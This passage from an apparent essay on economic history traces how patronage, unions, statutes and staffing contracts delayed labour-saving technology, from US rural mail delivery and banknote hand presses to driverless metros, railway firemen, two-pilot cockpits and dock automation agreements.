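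Postmasters fought rural delivery, and one congressman feared that he could not "outlive the resentment" of the men who would lose their income. It is hard to say how long this opposition delayed the service. Cost was also a serious objection. In 1893 Congress authorised $10,000 for a rural trial, but Grover Cleveland's administration refused to spend it because it expected the full service to be too expensive. The USPS Office of Inspector General's *Rural and Urban Origins of the U.S. Postal Service* (2019) gives some support to that fear, as rural delivery ran a deficit of about $40 million in 1914. Britain, Canada and France started rural delivery at around the same time as the United States or somewhat earlier, so the American delay was probably not very long.

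The United States was one of the last industrialised countries to offer parcel post, starting in 1913. The main opponents of the service were retailers and the private express companies that carried packages by rail, so an ordinary business lobby may have caused a longer delay than the Post Office's patronage, the largest pool in the government.

After the rural trials succeeded, Congress quickly expanded rural delivery. The number of rural routes grew from 1,214 in June 1900 to 39,277 in 1908. The number of fourth-class post offices fell from 70,000 or more in 1901 to about 41,000 by 1921.

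Kernell and McDonald (1999), in *Congress and America's Political Development*, explained why members of Congress would dismantle a patronage system that had served them well. A couple of hundred postmasters could help a member win an election, but a delivery route pleased every family along it. To get a route, 100 families had to sign a petition to their representative, who then recommended the route to the department and could take credit for it.

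Kernell and McDonald tested this by looking at which districts received the early routes. First-term Republicans facing difficult campaigns in 1900 received the most, and first-term Democrats in the same position received the fewest. Republicans who had unseated a Democrat in 1898 received 11 times as many routes as Democrats who had unseated a Republican. Kernell and McDonald concluded that members who wanted long careers in Congress, and needed services to offer voters, were an important force behind the change.

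The distribution of routes is strong evidence that politicians used the new service to win votes, but weaker evidence of who started it. Wells gives postal officials much of the credit, especially August Machen, who kept small trials going after a postmaster general had tried to end them. The department also had its own preferences, and refused routes to districts where few people could read, because they would produce little mail.

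The postmasters were also easier to remove than protected employees would have been. They did not come under civil service rules until 1912, according to The Pantagraph, a decade after the closures had begun. Even so, Congress and the department eased the effects on postmasters by keeping some offices open and giving some postmasters salaried positions. The department also ruled out home delivery within a quarter of a mile of a village post office without special approval. In 1916 rural carriers served 26 million people, while 10 million still relied on fourth-class post offices, and the duplication took years to end.

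Members of Congress also kept some of their patronage. Early rural carriers were political appointees, many of whom had collected the petition signatures for their own routes. Until well into the 1920s, the department consulted the local representative before appointing a carrier. Members had exchanged one set of jobs for another and gained a popular service. Government contracts could give politicians a similar reason to adopt machines quickly, since a company that sells machines can support a campaign as easily as a clerk can, but in the postal case the reward was votes.

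### The carriers and the motor car

The new carriers' routes overlapped and varied greatly in length because each had begun with a local petition. Some 4,300 carriers worked only four hours a day for the same pay as colleagues with much longer routes. In 1915 Postmaster General Albert Burleson ordered the department to replace horse-drawn routes with motorised ones of at least 50 miles wherever the roads allowed.

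The department eliminated nearly 1,000 routes in a year, and carriers without cars feared for their jobs. In 1916 Congress took away the postmaster general's power to revise rural routes. It set the length of a horse-drawn route at 24 miles and of a motorised one at 50, and it allowed new motorised routes only if customers along the way petitioned for them.

This is the closest case here to politicians protecting patronage workers from a machine. A carrier with a car could cover about twice the distance, so each time the department merged two horse-drawn routes, it eliminated roughly one carrier's job. Congress still allowed cars, but it moved the decision from the department, which would have saved money, to customers, who would save nothing and might have to walk farther for their mail.

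Farmers also objected to Burleson's plan, which forced them to change their addresses and move their mailboxes to the nearest paved road. Some were attached to a different town. The USPS Office of Inspector General describes rural members of Congress as acting for their constituents, who included both carriers and customers, so it is impossible to tell how much the carriers' jobs mattered on their own.

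Rural mail carriers were unusually good at getting customers to take their side. They formed a national association in 1903, which used its newsletter to tell them when a bill affecting their pay was before Congress. People along the routes then wrote to their representatives in support. In the 12 years after rural delivery became permanent in 1902, Congress raised rural carriers' wages five times, while city carriers and clerks got one raise.

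## What have public-sector unions done about labor-saving machines?

The rural carriers had an association that could lobby Congress but could not bargain with the Post Office. A union that can do both has more ways to respond to a machine, and private-sector craft unions had tried most of them by the 1920s. Barnett (1926), in *Chapters on Machinery and Labor*, followed four machines into American print shops, stone yards and bottle factories, and sorted what the unions did into five policies:

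- Oppose the machine, by banning it or by demanding terms that make it unprofitable.
- Accept lower pay for handwork, so that the old method can compete.
- Place handworkers on the machine, at something like their old wage.
- Limit entry to the trade, usually by taking fewer apprentices.
- Share out the remaining work, through shorter hours or by rotating jobs.

The stonecutters opposed the stone-planing machine. Some local unions banned the planer and refused stone that planers had cut elsewhere, while others allowed only a fixed number of planers per handcutter. The Flint Glass Workers instead demanded the same piece rate for bottles made on a semi-automatic machine as for hand-blown ones. Barnett has no doubt that both unions slowed the adoption of the machines. But employers moved the work to non-union plants or hired non-union men, and the unions did nothing useful with the time they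 had gained. Probably half of all American stonecutters left the trade between 1900 and 1910.

Accepting lower pay did not work much better. When a fruit-jar maker started a plant with non-union men, the bottle blowers cut their rate by 45%, but the firm still bought machines the next year.

The great success was the printers' response to the linotype, which set type from a keyboard. In 1889 their national union ruled that only trained printers could run typesetting machines in union shops. Local unions opened schools to teach the machine and accepted lower wages for members while they learned it. A linotype operator did the work of about four hand compositors, and some 7,500 machines were running by 1904. Barnett estimated the potential loss at 36,000 jobs. This estimate started from 30,000 displaced compositors, rose to 45,000 because many machines ran for more than one shift, and was then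 cut by a fifth because the working day had become shorter.

The real loss was far smaller. Fifteen New York offices that installed 293 linotypes went from 1,512 printers to 968, a loss of fewer than two jobs per machine, and after 1897 cheaper printing created more work than the machines took away. Barnett thought the union's rule mattered less than it seemed to, because employers wanted printers on the linotype anyway. A good printer produced more with it. Skill gave the bottle blowers no such advantage, because the fully automatic bottle machine ran at the same speed whoever tended it. They tried four of the five policies at one time or another, but their numbers still fell from nearly 10,000 in 1907 to about 1,500 in 1924.

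Barnett concluded that unions had done much more to support the wages of workers who kept their jobs than to increase the number who did. Displacement depended mainly on how much labor the machine saved and how fast it spread, and unions could affect it only within narrow limits.

Barnett acknowledged that opposition could succeed for a time if the machine saved little and the union completely controlled the other workers the employer needed. This resembles Comin and Hobijn's finding that lobbies can delay a modest improvement but not a large one. But Barnett's cases all come from private business, and government workers can also ask the legislature that funds their office to ban the machine.

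### Hand presses for paper money

The clearest case of such a ban concerns American banknotes, which the Treasury's Bureau of Engraving and Printing prints from engraved steel plates. A printer inks the plate, wipes it so that ink stays only in the engraved lines, and presses damp paper into them. In the nineteenth century, a plate printer and an assistant did this on a hand-operated press, four notes to a sheet.

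The Bureau of Engraving and Printing received a steam-powered alternative on 30 January 1878, according to its *BEP History* (2004). The Bureau used it for tax stamps and some of the work on currency, then gave it up in July 1889. The immediate reason was that Congress had sharply cut the royalties the government could pay, and the patent holders withdrew their permission.

The Bureau brought back power presses in 1894 to print postage stamps. This time it bought the machines outright, which avoided the royalty limit. Organised labor did not object, because private firms had printed stamps on power presses before the government took over the job, so no hand printer at the Bureau was losing work he already had.

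For currency, however, Congress ordered on 1 July 1898 that from then on "all bonds, notes, and checks shall be printed from hand-roller presses". The order was a proviso in an annual spending law, in the paragraph that set aside $575,000 for the plate printers' wages. The printers were paid by the sheet, so a faster press would have reopened the question of how much to pay them per sheet. In March 1899 Congress extended the rule to the faces of most tax stamps, including those for beer, whiskey and cigars.

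The proviso includes no reason for the rule. Congress later lifted the ban, for tax stamps in 1907 and for currency in stages, and the Bureau went on to print all its currency on power presses. Those decisions fit poorly with an argument the printers may have made, that slow handwork was worth the expense because it made notes harder to counterfeit.

Stamps and banknotes make a good comparison because the same Bureau printed both from engraved plates. It had owned power presses since 1894 and used them for stamps at once, but did not use them for currency until 1912. Banknotes need finer work than stamps, so the 18-year gap does not reflect union influence alone. For the last 14 of those years, however, the law left the Bureau's managers no choice of press for currency.

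### The Treasury's offer to Gompers

By about 1910 the Bureau was running out of room. The Treasury told Congress that it would have to enlarge the building if it kept the hand presses, but not if it installed power presses. Most of what is known about the bargaining that followed comes from a hostile source, De Leon's (1911) editorial *Gompers and the Treasury Department* in a socialist daily. It reported that Congress had repealed the hand-press rule and that Samuel Gompers, head of the American Federation of Labor, objected because the new presses would displace workers.

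According to De Leon, the Treasury replied with assurances that the Bureau would need no more employees than it already had, and that its work was growing so fast that it would not dismiss anyone. The Treasury also said that the printers would find power presses safer and less of a strain, and that taxpayers would save at least $700,000 a year.

De Leon despised both sides. He thought Gompers's unions protected a privileged minority of workers, and that a real labor movement would welcome the machine and demand shorter hours. His account of the Treasury's promise is plausible because he had no reason to make the Treasury look generous, but the savings figure is only the Treasury's claim as he reported it.

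The $700,000 saving also exceeds the $616,400 that Congress had set aside for plate printers' wages in the 1899 law. The Bureau had grown since then, and Congress added $130,000 for plate printers in a single supplementary spending act in March 1911 (Congress, 1911). Even so, the Bureau could not have cut its current costs by $700,000 while keeping all its printers. Most of the saving must have been future spending that the Treasury expected to avoid on new printers, assistants and floor space. An employer whose workload is rising can more easily promise no dismissals, because growth uses up the labor that the machine saves.

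De Leon seems to have announced the repeal too early or mistaken a partial repeal for a complete one. The Monthly Catalog's *Hand-roller v. power presses* (1912) lists a congressional hearing, held from 29 January to 14 February 1912, on whether to print currency on power presses. According to the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, power presses returned on 26 August 1912, but only for part of the work on currency. Congress lifted the last restrictions on 3 January 1923. The hand-press section closed in August 1929, just after the government switched to smaller notes.

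The Bureau had the machine in 1878, returned it to currency work in 1912 and was free of legal limits on its use in 1923. The patent dispute explains the interruption from 1889, and the hand-press law explains the years from 1898 to 1912 and some of the delay after that. A shortage of space and a rising workload ended the delay. The change did not require defeating the printers, because employment at the Bureau kept rising. It peaked at 8,432 in November 1918, when the Bureau was printing the paper for the government's war borrowing.

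Gompers had given the opposite advice to workers in private business. Barnett quotes his autobiography, in which Gompers recalled urging the printers' union to control who used the linotype rather than fight the machine. One likely reason is that a newspaper, unlike a federal bureau, could leave the union. The Government Printing Office (1904) did adopt the compositors' solution. It chose the operators of its new machines from compositors it already employed, and reported that they were showing commendable skill.

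*Printing It Was Our Middle Name* (2017), published by the Government Printing Office (GPO), describes the office, which prints the government's books and documents, as steam-powered from its first day, with a 40-horsepower engine driving its presses. Printing from raised type was easier to mechanise than printing from engraved plates, so the contrast between the two proves little about unions. But because the GPO opened with steam presses, it had no hand printers who could ask Congress to keep the machines out.

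### Sorting the mail

The post office in Rotterdam began using a Dutch letter-sorting machine, the Transorma, in the early 1930s. An operator read each address and keyed a code, and the machine dropped the letter into the right bin. The United States tried a Transorma in Silver Spring, Maryland, in 1957, and installed large numbers of American-built machines in the 1960s and 1970s.

Unions probably had little to do with that lag of about 25 years. Postal workers could not bargain over pay before 1970, because Congress set their wages. Congress also controlled postage rates and the money for buildings and equipment, and for decades it left the Post Office short of capital. Depression and war also took up much of the period. Low wages may have mattered too, since they reduced the savings from replacing clerks with machines.

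In March 1970 postal workers in New York walked out illegally, and the strike spread to other cities. That summer Congress passed a law that turned the Post Office Department into the United States Postal Service. The law gave the unions the right to bargain over pay, kept the ban on strikes and required arbitration when talks deadlocked. The first national contract, in 1971, included a promise not to lay off regular employees.

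Management wanted the job guarantee removed in 1978, and an arbitrator imposed a compromise. Existing employees kept their protection for life, while people hired later would earn it after six years of service. The contracts also required management to tell the unions in advance about major new equipment and to offer the jobs it created to existing employees who could learn them. These terms combined the policy that had worked for the compositors with a guarantee of employment.

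The Postal Service continued to automate despite the protections. From 1982 it bought machines that read addresses and sprayed barcodes on envelopes, so that sorting machines could handle tens of thousands of letters an hour with two operators. When a machine could not read an address, it sent a picture to a clerk at a screen in another city. Management planned to give that work to contractors, but the union won the jobs for postal employees in arbitration. Many of those employees were temporary workers. The number of offices doing this work peaked in the late 1990s and then fell as the machines got better at reading handwriting.

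The no-layoff clause slowed the savings from automation. The Postal Service's career employment peaked at just under 800,000 in 1999, about 17 years after the first of the new address readers arrived, and fell below 500,000 by 2013. The Postal Service cut jobs through attrition and by paying people to retire early, including tens of thousands in a single round in 1992.

The machines only partly explain the fall in staffing. Mail volume more than doubled between 1970 and 1999, which created work for people who would otherwise have been surplus. Letters then moved to the internet, which would have shrunk the post office even without new machines. Staffing totals therefore can't isolate the effect of the clause. The clause clearly made quick staff cuts more expensive, and it may have made the unions less resistant to new machines, because the members who attended union meetings were not the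 people whose jobs were at risk.

### Trains without drivers

Postal managers could install machines alongside clerks and wait for the clerks to retire. A metro line is harder to automate gradually because a train either has a driver or doesn't. Kobe, Japan, opened a driverless line as early as 1981, and Lille, France, opened a driverless metro in 1983.

The Paris metro had many drivers and a history of strikes, and it first introduced driverless trains on a new line. Line 14 opened in October 1998, 15 years after Lille's driverless metro. Nobody lost a post, because the line had never had drivers.

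Line 1, which dates from 1900 and is among the city's busiest, took longer. The operator, RATP, had to replace the signalling, buy new trains and install platform-edge doors, mostly at night so that the line could stay open. Driverless trains began running among the ordinary ones in November 2011, and the last driver left the line in December 2012. RATP dismissed no one. It moved drivers to other lines or trained them as supervisors, and let the total number of drivers fall as people retired. RATP converted Line 4 the same way, and it has been fully driverless since the beginning of 2024.

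The gap between the two lines was therefore 14 years. Much of the delay was for engineering reasons, since RATP was very unlikely to rebuild its busiest line around a system it had not tried elsewhere, and old tunnels and curved platforms make automation harder regardless of unions. But converting one line at a time also made it easier for RATP to keep its promise to the drivers, because the network was large enough to absorb them, and a city with a single metro line could not have made the same offer.

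The unions had good reason to worry about losing bargaining power as well as jobs. During the long transport strikes of the winter of 2019–20, the driverless lines 1 and 14 kept running while most of the network was fully or nearly shut. Driverless lines weaken strikes, the drivers' main source of bargaining power, even if no driver loses a job. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's distinction between losing income and losing power almost exactly.

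New York has argued for decades over whether to run subway trains without conductors. Most of its trains carry a driver and a conductor, who opens and closes the doors and watches the platform. In 2000, London removed the guards from the last Underground line that still had them. Its Victoria line has run automatically with one person in the cab since 1968.

New York was early to automate trains. In January 1962 it put an automatic train on the short shuttle line under 42nd Street, with a driver standing by because the union had insisted. A fire destroyed the train in 1964, and the city did not replace it. Four decades later, the transit agency fitted the L line with a signal system that could drive the trains, and in 2005 it tried running some of them with one crew member. The union took the agency to arbitration. The arbitrator ruled that the agency had broken the contract, and the L kept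 both drivers and conductors even though its trains ran mostly automatically.

In June 2025 the state legislature passed a bill that would have moved the requirement for a second crew member from the contract into state law. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in December. The bill would have made the requirement harder to remove, because management can get a contract clause removed by offering something in return at the next negotiation, while repealing a statute requires a majority of legislators to take away something that transit workers value. The Bureau of Engraving and Printing spent 25 years getting rid of a rule set by statute.

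Supporters of two-person crews say that a conductor can see a passenger caught in a door, lead an evacuation from a tunnel and handle a frightening incident while the driver drives. These duties are real, and New York's trains are long and its platforms crowded and often curved. Opponents point out that other large metros run safely with one person or none, but some of those metros rely on platform doors and cameras that New York would have to buy to make the comparison fair. The delay continues in New York, where the obstacles to full automation include the very high cost of signals as well as the conductors' contract.

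### Computers in Indian insurance and banking

The delay was longest in India, where unions opposed the office computer. The government had nationalised life insurance in 1956, which gave the Life Insurance Corporation a monopoly and a large clerical workforce. In the mid-1960s the corporation tried to install computers in Bombay and Calcutta. Its employees feared for their jobs in a country where other jobs were scarce. In Calcutta, union members and their supporters kept watch outside Ilaco House day and night to stop the machine from going into service, and it never did its intended work there. The Bombay office did get its computer. Calcutta had stronger unions, and left-wing parties that backed them were gaining power in the state.

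India nationalised 14 of its largest banks in 1969, and bank unions resisted anything beyond simple accounting machines. Others in India also doubted that computers were a good idea, because computers had to be imported, foreign currency was scarce, and clerks' wages were low. Ministers worried about unemployment, and an official committee on automation advised caution in the early 1970s. Even a bank manager who was free to choose might have bought few computers in 1970. The case against computers was weaker by the early 1980s, because the number of branches and accounts had grown so quickly that the banks were struggling to balance their books.

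In September 1983 the main unions signed a settlement with the banks' association that allowed certain machines in limited numbers and for listed tasks. Settlements in 1987 and 1993 widened the list and removed most of the limits. In return the unions got extra pay for staff who operated the machines and assurances that existing employees would not lose their jobs to computers. In Barnett's terms, the unions moved from opposing the machine to claiming it, about 20 years after the first attempts to install one.

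Competition then pushed the state banks further than the settlements had required. From 1994 the government let new private banks open, and banks such as HDFC Bank and ICICI Bank started with computers in every branch and no ledger clerks whose jobs needed protecting. Customers could use a cash machine at a private bank instead of queueing at a state bank. The state banks computerised faster from the late 1990s, under pressure from both regulators and rivals. In 2000 and 2001 they offered staff money to retire early, and more than 100,000 accepted.

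## How did staffing rules and dock contracts slow automation in transport?

American railways, airlines and dock companies are mostly private businesses. A union that makes one of them keep unneeded workers risks losing the work to a competitor, as Barnett's stonecutters did. The risk is smaller if every competitor has to keep them too. Transport unions have therefore sought staffing rules in contracts that cover a whole country or coast, and in public safety regulations. These rules fix how many people must do a job, whatever equipment they use.

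### Firemen without a fire

On a steam locomotive, the fireman tended the fire and the boiler while the engineer drove. A diesel has no fire to tend. In 1937, when diesels were still rare, the firemen's union won a national agreement that put a fireman on most of them anyway, arguing that the engineer needed a second lookout. The agreement exempted engines with less than 90,000 pounds on their driving wheels, but the union contested some of those too. In November 1947 it sent a strike ballot to its members across the Pennsylvania Railroad in a dispute over three 88,000-pound yard engines that ran without firemen. The Presidential Emergency Board's *PEB 061 Report* describes the case. Presidents appoint these boards to investigate railway disputes that threaten a strike.

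Some states also fixed crew sizes by law. From 1907 Arkansas required six people on long freight trains, including a fireman and three brakemen. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1911 and upheld the state's crew laws again in 1968, years after railroads had stopped using steam engines.

Railway managers called this featherbedding, meaning employing more people than the work needs, and claimed in 1959 that it cost them $500 million a year. Time reported that the federal regulator had calculated that train crews worked only 57% of their paid hours in 1958, down from 64% in 1947. Pay rules contributed to the gap. A freight crew earned a full day's pay for 100 miles, so a faster train shortened the working day without reducing the wage.

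In 1960 the railways and unions agreed to a presidential commission with five members from each side and five from the public. The railway and union members quarrelled so much that the public members wrote almost all of the report, according to Time's *Railroads*. In February 1962 they recommended gradually eliminating the jobs of more than 40,000 firemen on freight and yard engines. The union members dissented, and the railways accepted the report reluctantly.

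The report was not binding, and by the summer of 1963 the country faced a national rail strike. On 28 August, Congress ordered the two sides into binding arbitration, the first time it had done so in peacetime. The arbitrators issued their award on 26 November. According to the National Mediation Board's *1964 Annual Report* (1964), the award set out how the railways could cut firemen's posts but sent the dispute over the rest of the train crew back to negotiation.

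The award abolished 90% of the firemen's posts without dismissing most of the firemen. The Harvard Crimson's *The Railroads* (1963) reported that 3,500 of 40,000 would lose their jobs, with partial benefits while they looked for work. The rest would stay until they died, retired, quit or were offered a comparable job by their railway. Time gave a lower total of 33,000 freight and yard firemen.

The award later expired, and the dispute was back in federal court by 1966. In 1985 another presidential board recommended eliminating the remaining 5,000 or so jobs by attrition. The Los Angeles Times' *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen's Jobs Are a Thing of the Past* quotes the board as noting that the railways had completed the change from steam to diesel 26 years earlier. The number of firemen fell from 33,000 or 40,000 to 5,000 over 22 years, a decline of 8% or 9% a year, which is not much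 faster than people leave an occupation that has stopped hiring.

The firemen's contract delayed the labor savings from diesel locomotives but did not noticeably delay their adoption. Railways replaced nearly all their steam engines within about two decades because diesels saved so much on fuel and repairs, even with a fireman on board. The Senate similarly delayed labor savings by keeping operators on its automatic elevators. The contract protected firemen's jobs but not railway jobs in general, which fell from 1.4 million in 1947 to about 790,000 in 1960.

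### Two people on a freight train

Later bargaining reduced most American freight crews to two, an engineer and a conductor. The unions then asked the government to stop the number from falling to one. The Federal Railroad Administration, the safety regulator, proposed a crew-size rule in 2016, dropped it in 2019 and adopted one in 2024. *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* requires at least two crew members, except for certain one-person operations that the agency considers to pose no significant safety risk.

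According to FreightWaves' *Feds mandate 2-person minimum for most train crews*, a large railway that wants to run one-person trains must petition the agency, go through public comment and show that it can maintain safety. Smaller railways can start or continue one-person operations by notifying the agency and meeting its standards. TTD, a federation of transport unions, noted that at least 11 states had passed two-person laws by the time of the federal rule. In April 2026 the agency asked for public comments on a request from a small line, the First Coast Railroad, to run one-person trains. The federal rule was still in force that August.

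Supporters of the rule note that some freight trains are over three miles long. If a train breaks down across a road, a conductor can walk back to inspect it while the engineer stays at the controls. A second person may also notice a signal a tired engineer missed. The Association of American Railroads replies that no evidence connects crew size to safety, according to Trains' *FRA issues rule requiring two-person train crews*. The regulator conceded in its 2016 proposal that it had no conclusive statistics either way.

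The best-known accident involving a one-person crew happened in July 2013, when an engineer parked an oil train on a slope in Quebec and set too few handbrakes. The train rolled into Lac-Mégantic and killed 47 people. Canadian investigators could not determine whether a second crew member would have prevented the accident. Many European freight trains run with one driver, but they are far shorter than American ones.

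A rule that keeps one-person trains rare also limits the evidence about them. The 2024 rule partly addresses this by requiring railways that win approval to report every year on the safety of their one-person operations. Requiring a railway to assess the risks before it removes a crew member therefore seems easier to justify than requiring any fixed crew size.

### From three in the cockpit to two

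A long-distance airliner of the 1940s might carry two pilots, a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer, who watched the engines and fuel. Better instruments replaced the navigator and the radio operator first. *The third man* (Komons, 1987), a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) history, dates the US dispute over the flight engineer from 1947 to 1981.

Boeing's 737 could fly with a crew of two. According to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*, United Airlines received its first 737 in February 1968 but had to fly its 737s with a crew of three until 1981, while airlines elsewhere used two. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main American pilots' union, wanted a third person in case one pilot fell ill or the workload rose suddenly. ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* maintains that the union gave way only after tests proved a crew of two safe.

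In August 1980 the FAA approved a new McDonnell Douglas jet, the DC-9-80, for a crew of two. The pilots' union threatened to walk out in March 1981, and the government averted the strike by promising an inquiry. On 5 March President Reagan appointed a three-member task force to review the FAA's decision and advise on the coming Boeing 757 and 767. The President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement (1981) reported on 2 July that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely.

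The pilots' dispute ended much more cleanly than the firemen's, probably because the crew size is built into an aircraft. Airlines kept flight engineers on their older jets until those jets retired, so the engineers' jobs disappeared gradually as the fleet was replaced. Aircraft makers also needed a decision on crew size before they finished the new cockpits. In Australia, Ansett took its 767s with a third cockpit seat because of its unions, so the same aircraft flew with different crew sizes in different countries.

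Airline accident rates have fallen a long way since 1981, which gives no support to the union's fear that removing the flight engineer would make flying more dangerous. But better engines, training and warning systems account for much of the fall, so it does not show that a crew of two is as safe as a crew of three.

### One pilot

The next step would be flying with a single pilot. ALPA's *Multiplying Engagement* (2026) describes a two-phase proposal that Airbus and Dassault, the French maker of business jets, brought to European regulators. In the first phase, called extended minimum crew operations, one pilot would fly during the cruise while the other slept. In the second, one pilot would fly the whole trip with occasional help from someone on the ground.

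The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began studying single-pilot flight in 2021. In 2025 it concluded that, with present cockpits, one pilot could not be shown to be as safe as two, according to Gilbert (2025), in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*. The agency now wants "smart cockpit" technology to be proven first in normal two-pilot flights, including systems that reduce workload and detect whether a pilot is alert or incapacitated. Goytia (2025), in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, reported that the agency had already delayed its decision from 2027 to 2030.

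The unions have campaigned against the proposal since 2023 under the slogan "Safety Starts with 2". In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation brought cabin crew, air traffic controllers and ground staff into the campaign, as its *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* announced. ALPA credits pressure from pilots for the European retreat. That may be partly true, but the reason EASA gave was that safety had not been proven. Doctors have raised similar concerns. *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (Simons, Maher and colleagues, 2025) treats the two-pilot flight deck as one of the main safeguards against medical risk.

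A second pilot is also harder to replace than a flight engineer was. When crews shrank from three people to two, one pilot could still land the aircraft if the other collapsed, but a single-pilot aircraft has to be able to land itself. For this reason, Airbus executive Christian Scherer has called single-pilot flight, which he considers technologically feasible, practically the same as flight with no pilot, according to AVweb's *ALPA President Blasts Airbus-Driven Single-Pilot Initiative*. Pilots can also be a danger themselves, as in 2015, when a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing everyone on board.

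The strongest experimental evidence for requiring two pilots comes from an FAA and NASA study in which airline pilots flew a 737 simulator with and without a second pilot. ALPA's *Two Pilots on Every Flight Deck are Critical* reports that pilots working alone dropped tasks, used checklists less and made more errors, even after fairly minor problems. ALPA is a pilots' union and has an interest in the result. The 737 cockpit is also designed for two, so the study shows little about a cockpit designed for one.

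American regulators have also become stricter about small jets, where airline unions have much less at stake. Since 1984 the FAA had let some owners of Cessna Citations fly alone in models approved for two pilots, at first because it had no data showing that this was less safe. It ended the practice in September 2026, citing safety concerns and widespread violations in its *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026). A month later, according to Ryan's *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path* (2026), FAA head Bryan Bedford was open to a new route to single-pilot approval with more training and changes to the aircraft.

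### How Pacific dockworkers sold their working rules

Work rules on the Pacific coast docks kept many people employed. In some gangs, four men worked while four rested. Cargo that arrived ready for loading might have to be put down on the dock and handled again. Harry Bridges, who led the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), concluded in the late 1950s that his members could resist machines for only so long, according to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*.

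On 18 October 1960 the union signed an agreement with the employers to give up those rules in return for money. Under the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), the employers could use labor-saving devices and no longer had to hire "unnecessary men". They could bring machines into a ship's hold and take out an equal number of workers, so long as four stayed. If the two sides could not agree on staffing for a new method, the employer's plan took effect while the dispute went through the grievance process.

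In return, the employers would pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that both sides controlled. With $1.5 million already saved, the total came to $29 million. One part of the fund guaranteed registered dockworkers a minimum number of paid hours a week if machines reduced their work, and the other paid for benefits such as early retirement. The union promised not to stop work over disputes, and the employers could cut their payments by up to $13,650 for each day of a forbidden stoppage.

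Once the men had a guarantee, forklifts could ease their work without threatening their pay, and the union soon wanted more machines. It complained that employers were getting their extra output by loading more work onto the men, and in 1963 it demanded forklifts and other equipment, according to Air Freight News.

### When a buyout works

In a buyout, an employer pays workers to give up a rule or a job. This can make both sides better off if a machine saves the employer more than the workers lose. Suppose a machine saves $40,000 a year, after its own costs, for each docker it replaces, and the docker's next-best job would pay $25,000 a year less. Any payment between $25,000 and $40,000 a year would leave both better off.

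The docker also has to believe that the payments will continue. If p is the docker's estimate of the probability that the employer keeps the promise, L the yearly loss and S the yearly saving, a deal is possible only if

L / p ≤ S

In the example, p must be at least 0.625. A docker who thinks the promise has only an even chance of being kept will ask for $50,000, which is more than the machine saves. The employer then keeps paying for unneeded work, although both sides would prefer a deal they trusted.

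Dockworkers had several reasons to doubt the 1960 agreement. If the fund ran short, the employers could reduce every benefit in proportion. The guarantee did not cover hours lost to a weak economy, and a docker with less work could not easily tell whether the economy or the machines were responsible. The agreement also lasted only until July 1966, and the machines would remain after it ended.

Dockworkers had better security than the permit clerks discussed earlier, who would have lost their influence along with their jobs. Most dockworkers kept working, so they could still shut the ports if employers broke the next agreement. Union trustees shared control of the fund, and an outside arbitrator could settle disputes. Cargo also grew during the 1960s, so the employers never had to pay the wage guarantee. When containers later threatened far more jobs, the union struck for more than four months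 in 1971 and 1972 and won a new pay guarantee, which still exists.

The employers paid for the buyout out of their savings, but taxpayers bore part of the cost. The employers wanted to deduct the payments from their taxable income, and the parties would have had to renegotiate the agreement if the employers could not deduct them. The guarantee covered only fully registered workers, which left out newer and casual ones. People who would have become dockworkers also lost out, since attrition meant fewer openings, and nobody represented them in the talks.

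A generous buyout can also lead unions to make expensive demands of other employers. The Southern Pacific railway practically guaranteed to keep all its telegraphers until they died or retired, and their union then demanded a veto over job cuts at 33 other railways, according to Time's *Public Policy*. A 1962 ruling against the union was a severe setback.

### The Atlantic and Gulf coasts

Dockworkers from Maine to Texas belong to a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA). It also won compensation in 1960, but as a charge on containers. On 16 November, arbitrators in New York ordered shipping companies to pay up to $1 a ton on containers that other workers had filled away from the pier. The ILA's current *Master Contract* with USMX, the employers' alliance, still includes that dollar and five later charges, for a total of $5.60 a ton. The charge on a container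 with ten tons of cargo is usually $56, of which $45 goes to dockworkers' supplementary pay and health care and most of the rest to a fund that supports local health, vacation and holiday plans. Unlike the Pacific fund, the charge did not give employers a general right to reduce crews.

In October 2024, 45,000 ILA members struck for three days. They went back to work with a 62% raise over six years, which takes the top hourly wage from $39 to $63, and settled the rules on automation in January 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. Donald Trump, then president-elect, had issued a statement against port automation in December 2024.

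The contract, which runs to September 2030, bans fully automated terminals and remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which lift containers on and off ships. The ban on full automation was already in the previous contract, before the strike (S&P Global, 2023). Employers may remotely operate the cranes that stack containers in the yard, but each new one needs at least one operator whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at once. If one person could otherwise supervise four cranes, this rule would quadruple the number of operators.

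Under the Pacific agreement, an employer could start with its own staffing plan and argue about it afterwards. On the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, an employer must complete a review before it buys the equipment. Local talks may take 120 days, and a joint committee then has 30 days. After that, there are 30 days to start arbitration and 30 more for a decision once the hearing ends. The whole process can take seven months, plus the hearing. An operator that installs technology in violation of the rules pays $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to admit the violation, the union may withhold labor.

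Staffing rules and dock contracts slow automation but don't stop it. According to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, the Port of Virginia plans to add 36 semi-automated cranes to the 116 it already has, and other ports will probably follow.

### Are automated terminals more productive?

According to Fortune (2025), port operators argue that American ports are falling behind more automated ones such as Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of automation, because those ports also differ from American ones in working hours, layout and ship size.

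Broader studies are less favourable to the operators. In 2018 the consultancy McKinsey reported that automated ports had cut running costs by 15% to 35%, but that their productivity had fallen by 7% to 15%. The OECD's International Transport Forum concluded in 2021 that automated ports are generally no more productive than conventional ones. A skilled crane operator could handle a crooked container or a badly parked truck faster than the automated systems of that time. Automation offered savings on wages, denser stacking and steadier work at night. Both studies predate recent advances in AI, so newer equipment may do better.

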